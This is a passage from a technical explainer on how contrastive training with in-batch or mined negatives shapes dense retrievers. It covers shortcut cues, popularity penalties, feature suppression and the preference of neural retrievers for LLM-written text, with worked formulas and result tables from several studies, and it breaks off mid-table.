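$$\nabla_{q_i} L_i = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\sum_j P_{ij}\,d_j - d_i\right),$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to document $j$ and $d_i$ is the right document's vector. If the model is nearly certain of the right document, the two terms cancel and learning stalls. They also nearly cancel if the strongest negative has almost the same vector as the right document. When that negative is the only competitor and has a probability of 0.5, the gradient's length is $0.63/\tau$ if the cosine between the two documents is 0.2, but $0.10/\tau$ if it is 0.98. A retriever that has learned only topics will give similar vectors to documents on the same topic, so it may be slow to separate them even when the batch contains the right negative.

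Dutta and colleagues trained RoBERTa with several ways of filling a batch of 128. On MS MARCO, the training loss with random batches soon stopped falling. The loss stayed higher with batches rebuilt at every epoch (one pass through the data) to contain harder negatives, and the finished retrievers were better:

| How the batches were filled | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | Natural Questions, Recall@10 | TriviaQA, Recall@10 |
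|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.4 | 45.1 | 48.7 |
| Similar examples together, grouped once before training (B3) | 23.4 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| Similar queries together, regrouped every epoch (NGAME) | 26.8 | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Documents that score high for a query but differ from its right document, regrouped every epoch (HOBIT) | 27.4 | 52.4 | 52.5 |

The second row shows that grouping similar examples is not enough. Dutta and colleagues attribute its poor results to the batches staying fixed while the model changed. HOBIT kept its lead of about seven points over random batches on Natural Questions at batch sizes from 64 to 512. These scores are averages over ordinary test queries, so they show that easy negatives limit a retriever but don't show which shortcuts it learned.

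### What a source cue is worth

The topic is at least part of what makes a document relevant. In-batch negatives reward a cue just as readily when it has nothing to do with relevance. Suppose a batch of 256 mixes eight datasets, with 32 pairs from each, and that both the queries and the documents have a style that identifies their dataset. A model that knows nothing gives each document a probability of 1/256. A model that recognises only the source can rule out the 224 documents from other datasets:

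| Batch | Loss without any cue | Loss with the source cue |
|---|---|---|
| Eight sources mixed | ln 256 = 5.55 | ln 32 = 3.47 |
| One source | ln 256 = 5.55 | ln 256 = 5.55 |

In the mixed batch, the cue reduces the loss by more than a third, even though it carries no information about the query's content. In a single-source batch, every document has the cue, so it does not reduce the loss. Some developers use single-source batches for this reason.

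More generally, a cue that a query shares with its right document lowers the loss by $\ln K$ if it has $K$ equally common values. With a batch of 256, the loss can fall by only 5.55 in total, so a cue with 256 or more values, such as topic in the example with 1,000 topics, can remove most of it. A retriever that already recognises topics well would gain little from the source cue, but learning the source first shrinks the gradient for learning topics, which is the gradient starvation seen in classifiers.

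The source cue is useless if the deployed search engine covers a single collection. If it covers several, the cue can hurt retrieval, because the retriever will favor documents like those in the training dataset whose queries most resemble the user's, even when the answer is elsewhere.

### The best score for a given set of negatives

These examples are special cases of a general formula. Let $p(d \mid q)$ be the probability that document $d$ is the one labelled correct for query $q$, and let $p_n(d)$ be the distribution of the negatives.

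1. Draw one right document from $p(d \mid q)$ and $m$ negatives from $p_n(d)$, then shuffle them.
2. The probability of drawing these documents with $d_i$ as the right one is proportional to $p(d_i \mid q)\prod_{k \neq i} p_n(d_k)$.
3. Dividing by the product of $p_n$ over all the documents leaves the ratio $r_i = p(d_i \mid q)/p_n(d_i)$. The probability that $d_i$ is the right document is therefore $r_i/\sum_k r_k$.
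4. The contrastive loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these true ones. The model's probabilities are $e^{s_i}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$, where $s$ is the similarity divided by the temperature, so $e^{s_i}$ must be proportional to $r_i$.

Taking logarithms gives the best possible score:

$$s^*(q,d) = \log p(d \mid q) - \log p_n(d) + c(q).$$

The term $c(q)$ can be any number that depends only on the query. It shifts all the documents' scores equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

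With in-batch negatives, $p_n(d)$ is simply $p(d)$, the frequency with which a document is the right one across all training queries. Suppose a document consists of content $u$ and a style $a$, and that the right documents have the same mix of styles for every query and every kind of content. Then

$$s^* = \log\frac{p(u \mid q)\,p(a)}{p(u)\,p(a)} + c(q) = \log\frac{p(u \mid q)}{p(u)} + c(q).$$

The style cancels, because it is just as common among the negatives as among the right documents.

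Mined negatives come from a search of the whole collection, where the styles may be different. If a style occurs in 80% of right documents and 50% of mined negatives, then a document with the style gains

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

over an otherwise identical document without it. At a temperature of 0.05, that is a cosine difference of 0.07, which could easily change the order of two close results. With only unlabelled documents as negatives, the string "[X]" that Valentini and colleagues planted in 90% of relevant documents and 10% of unlabelled ones would be worth ln 81, or 4.4.

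In-batch negatives are mostly on other topics, so adding them to mined negatives reduces this advantage mainly among documents that the retriever would reject anyway. Among documents on the query's topic, nearly all the negatives are mined ones, and the best score still gives the style an advantage close to ln 4. A real retriever may not be able to score style differently for each topic, in which case it will learn an advantage between these two levels.

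Mined negatives can also turn a useful cue into a harmful one. If high word overlap with the query occurs in half of the right documents but in 90% of the negatives mined with BM25, the formula gives a document with high overlap a penalty of ln 9, or about 2.2. A retriever trained only on such negatives would learn to score documents lower for containing the query's words. With in-batch negatives, high overlap is rare among the wrong documents, so the retriever learns to reward it.

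The derivation depends on some assumptions:

- The negatives are independent draws from $p_n$. Random batches come close to this, but batches built from similar examples do not.
- Every document that can be right can also be a negative. Otherwise the ratio is infinite and the score has no upper limit.
- The model can represent any score, and it has enough data and training to reach the minimum. A cosine can't exceed 1, so a real retriever can only approximate a very large score.

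The third assumption matters most in practice. In the batch of 256 with no negative on the query's topic, the loss is only 0.012. If the retriever's underlying language model is biased toward some style from the start, removing that bias can lower the loss by at most that amount. In-batch negatives therefore don't reward a retriever for learning a bias toward a style, but they may do little to remove one it already has.

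A kind of document that is never the right answer in training, such as a navigation page or a table of numbers, never appears as an in-batch negative either. Both probabilities in the formula are then zero, so training does not determine the document's score. If the search engine's collection contains such documents, the retriever may rank them anywhere.

### The penalty on popular documents

Training with in-batch negatives also subtracts $\log p(d)$ from the score, where $p(d)$ is the share of training queries for which document $d$ is the right answer. This penalises documents that are right for many queries, because they appear in more batches and are negatives for most of the queries in them. Suppose two documents are equally likely to be right for a new query, but one is the right document for 1 in 1,000 training queries and the other for 1 in 100,000. The score that minimises the training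 loss is higher for the rarer document by ln 100, or about 4.6.

This matters most in recommender systems, where a few items receive much of the attention. Many of these systems use the same design as a dense retriever, with users in place of queries and items in place of documents, and call it a two-tower model. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations*, proposed a correction for the bias. *Cross-Batch Negative Sampling for Training Two-Tower Recommenders* (2021) also includes it. During training, the loss uses

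$$s(q,d) - \log p_n(d)$$

in place of $s(q,d)$. The best score then becomes $\log p(d \mid q) + c(q)$, without the penalty. The system leaves out the correction when it ranks items for a user.

Some methods deliberately favor popular negatives. According to Yang and colleagues, word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, draws negatives in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4. By the same formula, this would reduce the penalty in the example from 4.6 to 3.5. When they tested this rule on a recommender using Yelp data, training converged 1.6 times as fast as with uniform sampling, but performance was 24% lower.

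*Examining the Bias of In-Batch Sampling in Similarity Learning with Two-Tower Models* (Liu, Lin and Lin, 2026) calculates what in-batch sampling optimises on average. If a user has $n_u$ positive items and an item has $n_v$ positive users, training counts that pair as a negative with a weight proportional to $n_u n_v$. This exaggerates the importance of true negatives. It also means that training pushes true positives apart as well as together, and the push apart grows with $n_u n_v$. Dividing each negative's loss by $n_u n_v$ removes this weighting, and a second factor removes the influence of batch size.

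Liu and colleagues tested the pieces separately on MovieLens film ratings and EUR-Lex, a set of legal documents with subject labels. Losses that kept the popularity weight consistently did worse than matching losses without it. The gap was larger on MovieLens, where $n_u n_v$ averages 12,641, than on EUR-Lex, where it averages 115. The fully corrected loss gave stable results at every batch size, while results from ordinary in-batch sampling varied a lot. However, the towers were single linear layers, and the losses scored each pair separately. They left out the softmax loss family, which includes InfoNCE, so their results support the direction of the effect in dense retrievers but not its size.

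In search, the correction often has little effect. If every passage in the training data is the right answer to exactly one question, all passages are equally frequent, so the correction subtracts the same number from every score and changes nothing. It matters more when many questions have their answers in the same few pages, as with encyclopedia articles on famous people.

Removing the penalty on popular documents also removes the cancellation of style, because both come from the term $-\log p(d)$. Suppose half the documents in a collection have a certain style, but 80% of the relevant ones do. With exact frequencies, the corrected score gives the style an average advantage of ln 4, the same as with negatives drawn uniformly from the collection. This advantage is useful if users need such documents more often, but it is a shortcut if annotators merely saw more of them, because the resulting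 relevance prior will hide other documents.

### Features that contrastive training suppresses

The formula describes the best possible score, but a trained model can fall well short of it because of feature suppression, in which learning easy features keeps the model from learning others. Researchers have measured feature suppression in image models trained with contrastive losses. Much of this work uses SimCLR, which crops each image and changes its colors to make two altered copies, then treats them as a matching pair. The other images in the batch are the negatives.

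*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) placed two handwritten digits on one canvas, a small one of 20 × 20 pixels and a second one of varying size. After training, the researchers tested how well a simple classifier could read the small digit from the model's vectors. These are its accuracies, in percent:

| Training | Second digit 20 × 20 | 50 × 50 | 60 × 60 | 80 × 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
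| Supervised, with labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| None | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

When the second digit was large, SimCLR could match the two copies by that digit alone, and at the higher temperature it learned almost nothing about the small one. Lowering the temperature, which gives more weight to the most similar negatives, helped but did not solve the problem.

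In another experiment, the researchers attached a random number to each image as extra channels, identical in both copies. A few bits were enough to ruin what the model learned about the image itself, and changing the contrastive loss or batch size did not prevent this. The batch size needed to compensate grew exponentially with the number of bits. As in the source example, this is probably because only negatives that share the query's number force the model to use anything else. A number with $n$ bits has $2^n$ values, so only about one negative in $2^n$ shares it. Keeping 32 such negatives per image would take a batch of about 1,000 with 5 bits and 33,000 with 10.

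Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that an encoder can minimize the contrastive loss without learning every feature. In an idealized setting with independent, evenly distributed features and unlimited negatives, an encoder that ignores a given feature can reach the same minimum loss as one that represents it fully. They also trained 33 image encoders with different settings on pictures that varied in color, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss represented color better but shape and texture worse. A developer who chooses between retrievers by their training loss could therefore pick the one that relies most on an easy cue.

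With easy negatives, the encoders represented color well. With harder ones, they represented shape and texture well, at the expense of color. A second proof explains this trade-off by showing that any encoder that minimises the loss suppresses a feature shared by the right example and all the negatives. For a retriever, a single-source batch therefore removes the reward for recognising the source, as intended, but a batch in which every negative is on the query's topic removes the reward for recognising topics. A retriever trained only on such same-topic batches could become good at choosing among documents on the right topic but bad at finding that topic in a large collection.

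Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification, which makes the task harder without choosing new negatives. It shifts each vector by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss most, which lowers the right example's cosine by $\varepsilon$ and raises the negatives' cosines by $\varepsilon$. The method then averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. In the topic example, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ at a temperature of 0.05 would reduce the gap from 10 to 6 and raise the loss from 0.012 to 0.49, so training would continue. But the retriever does not have to use a new feature, because it could also lower the loss by separating topics more widely.

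### Identifiers planted in images and captions

The image experiments compare two copies of one picture, whereas a retriever has to match two different kinds of input. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) studied a closer equivalent, in which two separate encoders match photos with captions. They gave each photo a number unrelated to its content, drew the digits across the top of the photo and added them to the end of its captions. They then trained a small model, VSE++, from scratch and fine-tuned CLIP, a large model already trained to match images and text.

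They measured performance by adding up Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10 for finding captions from photos and photos from captions, so a perfect score is 600. When the test data also had the numbers, both models scored perfectly. The table shows their scores on test data without the numbers. The last two columns add a repair, either reconstruction of the caption (described below) or implicit feature modification:

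| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and reconstruction | With numbers and feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |

VSE++ fell to about chance. CLIP kept more of its ability but did worse than before any fine-tuning, so training on the numbers had damaged features it already had.

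The control experiments fit the formula well. When only the photos or only the captions had numbers, the numbers could not help match them, and performance did not change for CLIP and barely changed for VSE++. Putting the same number on every photo and caption also had no effect on CLIP, just as the source cue has no effect in a single-source batch. When the numbers came from a larger range, so that fewer pairs in a batch shared one, scores measured without the numbers fell further.

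Bleeker and colleagues conclude that contrastive losses are not enough to learn everything relevant in an image and its captions. Their experiment supports this for data in which a cue identifies every pair perfectly, but such data is rare in search. The closest real case may be a dataset in which each question contains a distinctive string from its document, such as a product code. The study also doesn't show that other losses would avoid the problem, and Shah and colleagues found similar neglect in ordinary classifiers.

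The reconstruction method, called latent target decoding, trains the model to use its own caption vector to predict a second language model's vector for the same caption. The caption vector must then keep information that the contrastive loss would let it discard. This recovered much of VSE++'s performance on Flickr30k but less on MS-COCO. Implicit feature modification helped CLIP but not VSE++, perhaps because CLIP already had other features it could use. Neither method restored the scores from clean data. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) adds that reconstruction takes too much computation for training at CLIP's scale.

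### A leak through batch normalisation

A developer can usually look for a shared cue in the data, but the training procedure can also create one. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), which introduced the image method MoCo, describes a case involving batch normalisation. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, rescales each internal value using the mean and variance over a group of examples, so an example's vector depends slightly on the others in its group.

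MoCo's training ran on several GPUs, each of which normalised its own share of the batch. A query image and its matching copy normally went to the same GPU, along with the same neighbours, so their vectors could carry traces of the same statistics. The model quickly reached a low loss without learning good representations. The researchers suspected it was using these traces to find the match, much as a retriever could use the source cue. They solved the problem by shuffling the matching copies among the GPUs before encoding, so that each copy had different neighbours from its query.

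*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) lists other remedies. SimCLR calculates the statistics across all GPUs together, and other methods use running averages or layer normalisation, which rescales each example by itself. BERT and most other text encoders already use layer normalisation, so this leak shouldn't affect them, but other traces of the procedure could. If a developer adds a dataset-specific instruction to both queries and documents, the instruction perfectly identifies each text's source in a mixed batch, even if the original texts had similar styles. A sudden drop in training loss without any improvement in retrieval is a reason to look for leaks like these.

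### Similarity in place of relevance

If topic alone is enough to reject most negatives, a retriever may learn to treat topical similarity as relevance. In *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) make this argument about assistants that search a user's earlier conversations. For example, a user may ask for a workout routine after revealing their age in a conversation about something else. That conversation matters for a safe answer but has little in common with the request.

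LUCid is a benchmark of 1,936 such requests. In three existing benchmarks, a relevant conversation was more similar to the request than a randomly chosen irrelevant one for 91–99% of requests, so a system could do well there by similarity alone. The figure was 51% in LUCid and 22% in its hardest part. A search with Contriever had a relevant conversation in its top ten for 34.5% of all LUCid requests but only 0.8% of those in the hardest part.

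Okite and colleagues suggest that contrastive training is the cause. The paired excerpts in Contriever's training resemble each other, and even labelled datasets mostly pair queries with similar texts. The in-batch negatives are mostly unrelated to the query. To the model, a relevant conversation about another subject therefore resembles a typical negative.

They present this as a hypothesis, and their results don't separate it from other explanations. They chose relevant conversations that were the least similar to the request and irrelevant ones that were similar to it, so any system that ranks by similarity must fail on this data, whatever caused it to rank that way. Picking ten of the 200 conversations at random would find a single relevant one 5% of the time, so 0.8% is worse than chance.

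General language models also failed when Okite and colleagues asked them to rank 30 candidates. GPT-5.4-mini placed the relevant conversation in the top ten for 8.2% of the hardest requests, compared with about 33% by chance. That model was not trained as a retriever with in-batch negatives, so such negatives can't be the whole explanation for the failure. Telling another model, Qwen-3.5-27B, to look beyond surface similarity raised its score from 12.9% to 34.9%, roughly the level of chance.

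The formula implies that the matching pairs are more to blame than the negatives. If the training data often paired requests for workouts with conversations that reveal a user's age, $p(d \mid q)/p(d)$ would be high for those conversations, and the best score would rank them highly. A model trained with in-batch negatives can learn such links, but doing so would barely reduce the training loss when similarity already explains nearly all the pairs. A direct test would add such pairs to the training data and keep the negatives the same.

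### Which shortcuts to expect from in-batch training

The main question about a suspected cue is whether it links a query to its own document or belongs to the document alone:

| Cue | Examples | Effect of random in-batch negatives | What changes the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by a query and its right document, but by few negatives | Topic, earlier turns of a conversation, names, source | Encourage it | Negatives that also share it |
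| Belongs to right documents in general, whatever the query | Writing style, formatting | Suppress it, but weakly once the loss is low | Mined negatives that have it less often |
| Popularity of a document | A page that answers many questions | Penalise it | Correction by $\log p_n(d)$ |
| A kind of document that is never right in training | Navigation pages, tables | Leave its score undetermined | Negatives from the whole collection |

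Kim and Kim suspected that random negatives encouraged their retriever to follow the earlier turns, since few of those negatives come from the same conversation. The first row is consistent with this. The preference for early text may arise similarly. If the opening of a document shows what it is about, a retriever can reject random negatives without representing the rest of the document. Coelho and colleagues saw this bias appear when contrastive training began, although how web authors write may explain part of it.

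Brevity belongs in the second row if short documents are equally common among the right answers to all kinds of query. In-batch negatives would then not reward a preference for short documents, so that preference would be more likely to come from mined negatives, the underlying language model or the dilution of evidence in a single vector. Style can move from the second row to the first. For example, if medical queries are answered by formal documents and hobby queries by informal ones, style helps to match queries to documents, and in-batch negatives will reward its use.

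A developer can check these cases before training. For a property of documents, the developer only needs to measure its share among the right documents and among the negatives, then put both shares into the formula. For a cue that links queries to documents, the developer can count how many of each query's negatives share it. If a typical query has no such negatives, the batch provides almost no evidence that the cue is insufficient.

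The formula predicts that retrievers trained with mined negatives will learn a relevance prior like the one Valentini and colleagues found, since their probe learned from the same contrast between labelled documents and hard negatives. But they did not compare real retrievers trained on different negatives, so the agreement is only suggestive. A stronger test would keep the queries and correct documents the same and change only the negatives, as researchers have done for writing style.

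## Finding the cause of a preference for machine-written text

Many retrievers rank a machine-written passage above a human-written one with the same meaning. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, named this preference source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite every document in two test collections and gave each copy the relevance labels of its original. When neural retrievers searched the originals and copies together, they tended to rank the copies higher. The bias was even stronger in rerankers, which read the query and document together. As machine-written text spreads, source bias could make human writing harder to find, and people could exploit the bias to promote false information.

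Source bias is a good example of how to trace a cue to its origin, because researchers have proposed several causes and tested some of them by retraining retrievers.

### Measuring source bias

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, measure source bias by how much of the top of a ranking each source occupies. Each rank $i$ has the same weight as in nDCG, $w_i = 1/\log_2(i+1)$. If human documents hold the ranks $H$ among the top $k$ and machine-written documents hold the ranks $M$, the measure is the human share of the weight minus the machine share:

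$$\Delta\text{NDSR}@k = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i - \sum_{i \in M} w_i}{w_1 + \dots + w_k}.$$

Suppose a retriever returns these five documents:

| Rank | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine | 1.00 |
| 2 | Human | 0.63 |
| 3 | Machine | 0.50 |
| 4 | Human | 0.43 |
| 5 | Human | 0.39 |

The three human-written documents have 1.45 of the total weight of 2.95, and the two machine-written ones have 1.50. ΔNDSR@5 is therefore about −0.02, a slight preference for machine-written text. A value of −0.1 would mean that machine-written text has 55% of the weight. The measure ignores relevance, so five irrelevant machine-written documents would give −1.

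### Three explanations and what they predict

Machine-written text may suit retrievers better because retrievers and the models that write text have similar architectures and training. Dai and colleagues also found that the rewritten texts had more focused meanings with less noise, and suggest that this makes the texts easier to match to a query.

They also found that the rewritten texts had lower perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 10 means that a language model was on average as unsure of each word as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that retrievers treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance. They call source bias an inherent problem of retrievers built on language models.

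Huang and colleagues propose that retrievers learn the preference from labelled data. If the relevant passages are better written than the negatives, a retriever can learn to score well-written passages higher, and it will then favour machine-written text.

| Cause | Retrievers trained without relevance labels | What should change the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Shared architecture | Already prefer machine-written text | A different kind of model |
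| Low perplexity | Already prefer machine-written text | The perplexity of the documents |
| Labelled data | Have no consistent preference | The relevant passages or the negatives |

Results from keyword search don't distinguish between these explanations. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that word-matching methods vary in which source they prefer. This is consistent with all three explanations, because BM25 contains no language model and doesn't learn from labels.

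### The evidence for perplexity

Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several sampling temperatures. A lower temperature makes a model choose more likely words, which lowers the perplexity of the text. The retriever ANCE gave higher scores to copies written at lower temperatures, and the correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 on three datasets. However, these correlations use average perplexities and scores, so they don't show whether perplexity predicts which of two passages scores higher.

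Wang and colleagues then used a two-stage regression to estimate the effect of perplexity on relevance scores. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from its source, and the second predicts its score from that predicted perplexity. The effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset.

This method assumes that a document's source affects its score only through perplexity. With just two sources, the estimate reduces to

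$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\text{mean machine score} - \text{mean human score}}{\text{mean machine perplexity} - \text{mean human perplexity}}.$$

If the machine-written copies score 0.02 higher and their perplexity is 10 lower, the estimate is −0.002 even if the retriever is responding to something else, such as the copies' length. The regression therefore can't separate perplexity from other differences between the sources.

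They argue that retrieval and language modelling push document vectors in similar directions. Under certain assumptions, changing a document's vector to make its words easier to predict also raises its score for a relevant query. But the retrieval loss in this proof includes only a query and its relevant document, not the negatives, which largely determine the cues that contrastive training rewards.

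Wang and colleagues also proposed a repair that subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity from each document's score. It reduced or reversed the preference for machine-written text in most of their tests. This doesn't confirm that perplexity causes the preference, because a penalty on low perplexity will lower the rank of machine-written text whatever the cause.

### Retrievers with and without relevance labels

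Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets from Cocktail, a benchmark that adds machine-written copies to the BEIR collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels all preferred machine-written text on all 14 datasets, with average ΔNDSR@5 values between −0.099 and −0.115.

The other eight were general-purpose embedding models and retrievers trained without relevance labels. They preferred machine-written text in only 45 of 112 combinations of model and dataset. One exception was GTE, a general-purpose model that preferred it on 13 datasets. The general-purpose models' training data may include relevance labels, so the eight are not a clean control.

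These results count against both explanations that imply every retriever built on a language model has the bias. They also contradict Wang and colleagues' prediction that better retrievers are more biased. BGE, another general-purpose model, had an average nDCG@5 of 0.60 and a bias of −0.013. DRAGON, which was trained on relevance labels, had almost the same nDCG@5 (0.59) but a bias of −0.099.

The 13 retrievers differ in many ways besides their labels, so Huang and colleagues also took three retrievers that had trained without labels and fine-tuned them on MS MARCO:

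| Retriever | Average ΔNDSR@5 before | Average after | Datasets with a machine preference before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.019 | −0.066 | 7 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| E5 | −0.020 | −0.107 | 8 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| SimCSE | +0.167 | −0.089 | 1 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

This is strong evidence that training on MS MARCO can create source bias, since each model started from the same weights. Training moved the preference towards machine-written text in 34 of the 42 comparisons. In the other eight, the retriever already preferred machine-written text, and training weakened that preference. For example, E5 went from −0.348 to −0.189 on NFCorpus. Fine-tuning therefore seems to move retrievers towards a moderate preference for machine-written text, whether they start above or below that level.

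The labels don't explain the preferences the retrievers had before fine-tuning. On MS MARCO, SimCSE began at +0.384, meaning that human passages had 69% of the weight. This preference was larger than the preference for machine-written passages in any of the five retrievers trained on labels. SimCSE was a poor retriever before fine-tuning, with an nDCG@5 of 0.245 there, so many of the documents in its top five were probably irrelevant. Its preference score may mostly reflect which irrelevant documents it ranked highly.

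Length is another possible cause, because Cocktail's machine-written passages are usually shorter than the originals and dense retrievers tend to favor short documents. Huang and colleagues used another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write new copies that averaged 3–45% longer than the originals, depending on the dataset. The five retrievers trained on labels still preferred the machine-written text in 64 of 70 cases, but their average bias shrank from −0.105 to −0.047. Length can't fully explain the preference, since it persisted when the human passages were shorter. It may account for a large part of the original bias, although the change of model could also have contributed to the drop.

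### How relevance labels could teach the preference

For labels to teach this preference, relevant passages must differ from the negatives in some of the same ways that machine-written text differs from human text. Huang and colleagues compared two properties on MS MARCO, perplexity and the typical rarity of a passage's words. These are the differences in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Perplexity | Word rarity |
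|---|---|---|
| Labelled relevant, compared with the rest of the collection | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| Machine-written, compared with human | −0.27 | +0.15 |

Both differences are in the same direction, but they explain little about individual rankings. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and retrieval score ranged from −0.033 to −0.021 for the five retrievers. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores, so perplexity by itself can't be the main cue.

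The document vectors can capture differences that nobody has named. For many MS MARCO queries, Huang and colleagues subtracted the vector of a BM25 negative from that of the relevant passage, then averaged the results to get the direction in which relevant passages differ from negatives. They calculated a second direction from pairs of machine-written and human-written passages.

In most datasets, the cosine between the two directions was above 0.108, which two random vectors with the same number of dimensions almost never reach. Real document vectors are not random, so Huang and colleagues also randomly swapped the machine and human passages within pairs. The original directions matched each other far better than the directions from the shuffled pairs did.

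The match supports the idea that a retriever which learns to recognise relevant passages will also favor machine-written ones. It doesn't show that training created the overlap, because both kinds of passage could have been in the same region before training simply because they were well written. Individual rewrites also varied widely around the average direction. In FEVER, the change in a passage's vector typically had a cosine of only 0.15 with the average, and for one passage the cosine was −0.22.

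### Changing only the negatives

If differences between relevant passages and negatives cause source bias, training with negatives that are written like relevant passages should reduce it. In-batch negatives are written this way because each is the relevant passage for another query. Under the formula for the best contrastive score, training with in-batch negatives should not reward style, while training with negatives mined from the whole collection should.

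Huang and colleagues tested this by training BERT retrievers on MS MARCO with the same settings but different negatives. These are averages over the 14 datasets:

| Negatives | ΔNDSR@5 | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| In-batch only | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| In-batch and one mined hard negative per query | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| One mined hard negative per query only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| Mined by BM25 from other queries' relevant passages | −0.023 | 0.478 |

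The first three rows follow the predicted order. Adding in-batch negatives to the mined ones reduced the bias only slightly, from −0.109 to −0.097, which also fits the formula.

The last row shows a test of whether the difficulty of mined negatives causes the bias. BM25 still selected negatives that resembled the query, but only from passages that annotators had labelled relevant to another query. The bias was as small as with in-batch negatives, which suggests that the source of the negatives matters and that mining hard negatives doesn't create the bias by itself.

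This control doesn't fully match the difficulty of ordinary hard negatives. Labelled passages are a small part of the collection, so the one closest to a query is probably less similar to it than the closest passage overall. The lower nDCG@5 is consistent with easier negatives. A stricter test would match negatives from both groups on BM25 score.

Averaging bias across datasets also makes in-batch training look more effective than it was. In-batch training reduced the average bias by about three quarters compared with the usual mixture of negatives, but part of that drop came from slight preferences for human text on some datasets cancelling preferences for machine-written text on others. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds and averaged the size of the bias regardless of direction. This average was 0.041–0.053 with in-batch negatives only and 0.085–0.100 in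 the two conditions with ordinary mined negatives, so in-batch training removed about half of the bias.

On TREC-COVID, a collection of biomedical papers, the bias was still −0.182 with in-batch negatives only and −0.158 with BM25 negatives from other queries' relevant passages, so something other than the negatives must contribute to it. Contriever and E5 already preferred machine-written text on TREC-COVID before any training on labels, with biases of −0.135 and −0.224.

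Length is a plausible cause, because the machine-written copies in TREC-COVID are 16% shorter than the originals. With the longer copies, the bias shrank for four of the five retrievers trained on labels, and coCondenser's fell from −0.340 to −0.056. Testing the in-batch retriever on the longer copies would show whether length explains its remaining bias too. The dataset has only 50 queries, so these figures are rough. Huang and colleagues describe relevance labels as a plausible contributor to source bias, not its only cause.

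### Removing the difference from the vectors

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias without retraining. They took the average direction from human to machine-written passages, scaled it to length one and called it $n$. They then removed that direction from each passage vector $v$:

$$v' = v - (v^{\top}n)\,n.$$

Suppose $n = (1, 0)$, a human passage has the vector (0.1, 0.8), and its machine-written copy has (0.3, 0.8). Projecting out $n$ turns both vectors into (0, 0.8), so the two passages get the same score for every query. Real pairs also differ in other directions, and the projection leaves those differences in place.

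To test whether the repair carries over to new data, they estimated $n$ from 1,100 pairs in other datasets each time. These are the results over all 14 datasets, with the last column calculated from the size of each dataset's bias regardless of direction:

| Retriever | Average before | Average after | Average remaining | Size remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −0.106 | −0.014 | 13% | 39% |
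| RetroMAE | −0.099 | −0.039 | 39% | 44% |
| coCondenser | −0.104 | −0.055 | 53% | 54% |
| TAS-B | −0.115 | −0.071 | 62% | 62% |
| DRAGON | −0.099 | −0.067 | 68% | 68% |

ANCE's 13% is misleading because the projection changed the model's bias on SciFact from −0.025 to +0.095, which offset some of the machine preference that remained on other datasets.

Huang and colleagues compared the projection with Wang and colleagues' perplexity correction on five of the datasets. The projection left 51.2% of the bias and the perplexity correction left 64.5%. Most of this gap came from ANCE, and the two methods were within two points of each other for three of the five retrievers. The projection also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 cases on text from a newer model, Qwen3-32B.

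These results show that the repair is useful, but they are weak evidence about the cause. Huang and colleagues calculated $n$ from machine-written and human passages, so removing $n$ should reduce the preference under any of the three explanations. Removing the direction that separates relevant passages from negatives would be a better test of the labelled-data explanation. That direction may also contain information that helps retrieval, so developers who remove it, or anything that overlaps with it, should check nDCG as well as the bias.

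### Following the bias through training

In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tracked source bias across stages of training. They used SciFact and NQ320K, a version of Natural Questions, with human-written and machine-written copies of each document. Their measure, Relative Δ, is the difference between the nDCG of the relevant human-written documents and that of the relevant machine-written documents in the same ranking, divided by the average of the two. It ranges from −200% to +200%, and negative values again mean a preference for machine-written text. Unlike ΔNDSR, it counts only relevant documents.

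These are the results for the top-ranked document. "Human text" and "machine-written text" mean that the retriever trained on that version of the dataset on which it was tested:

| Training | Contriever, SciFact | Contriever, NQ320K | E5, SciFact | E5, NQ320K |
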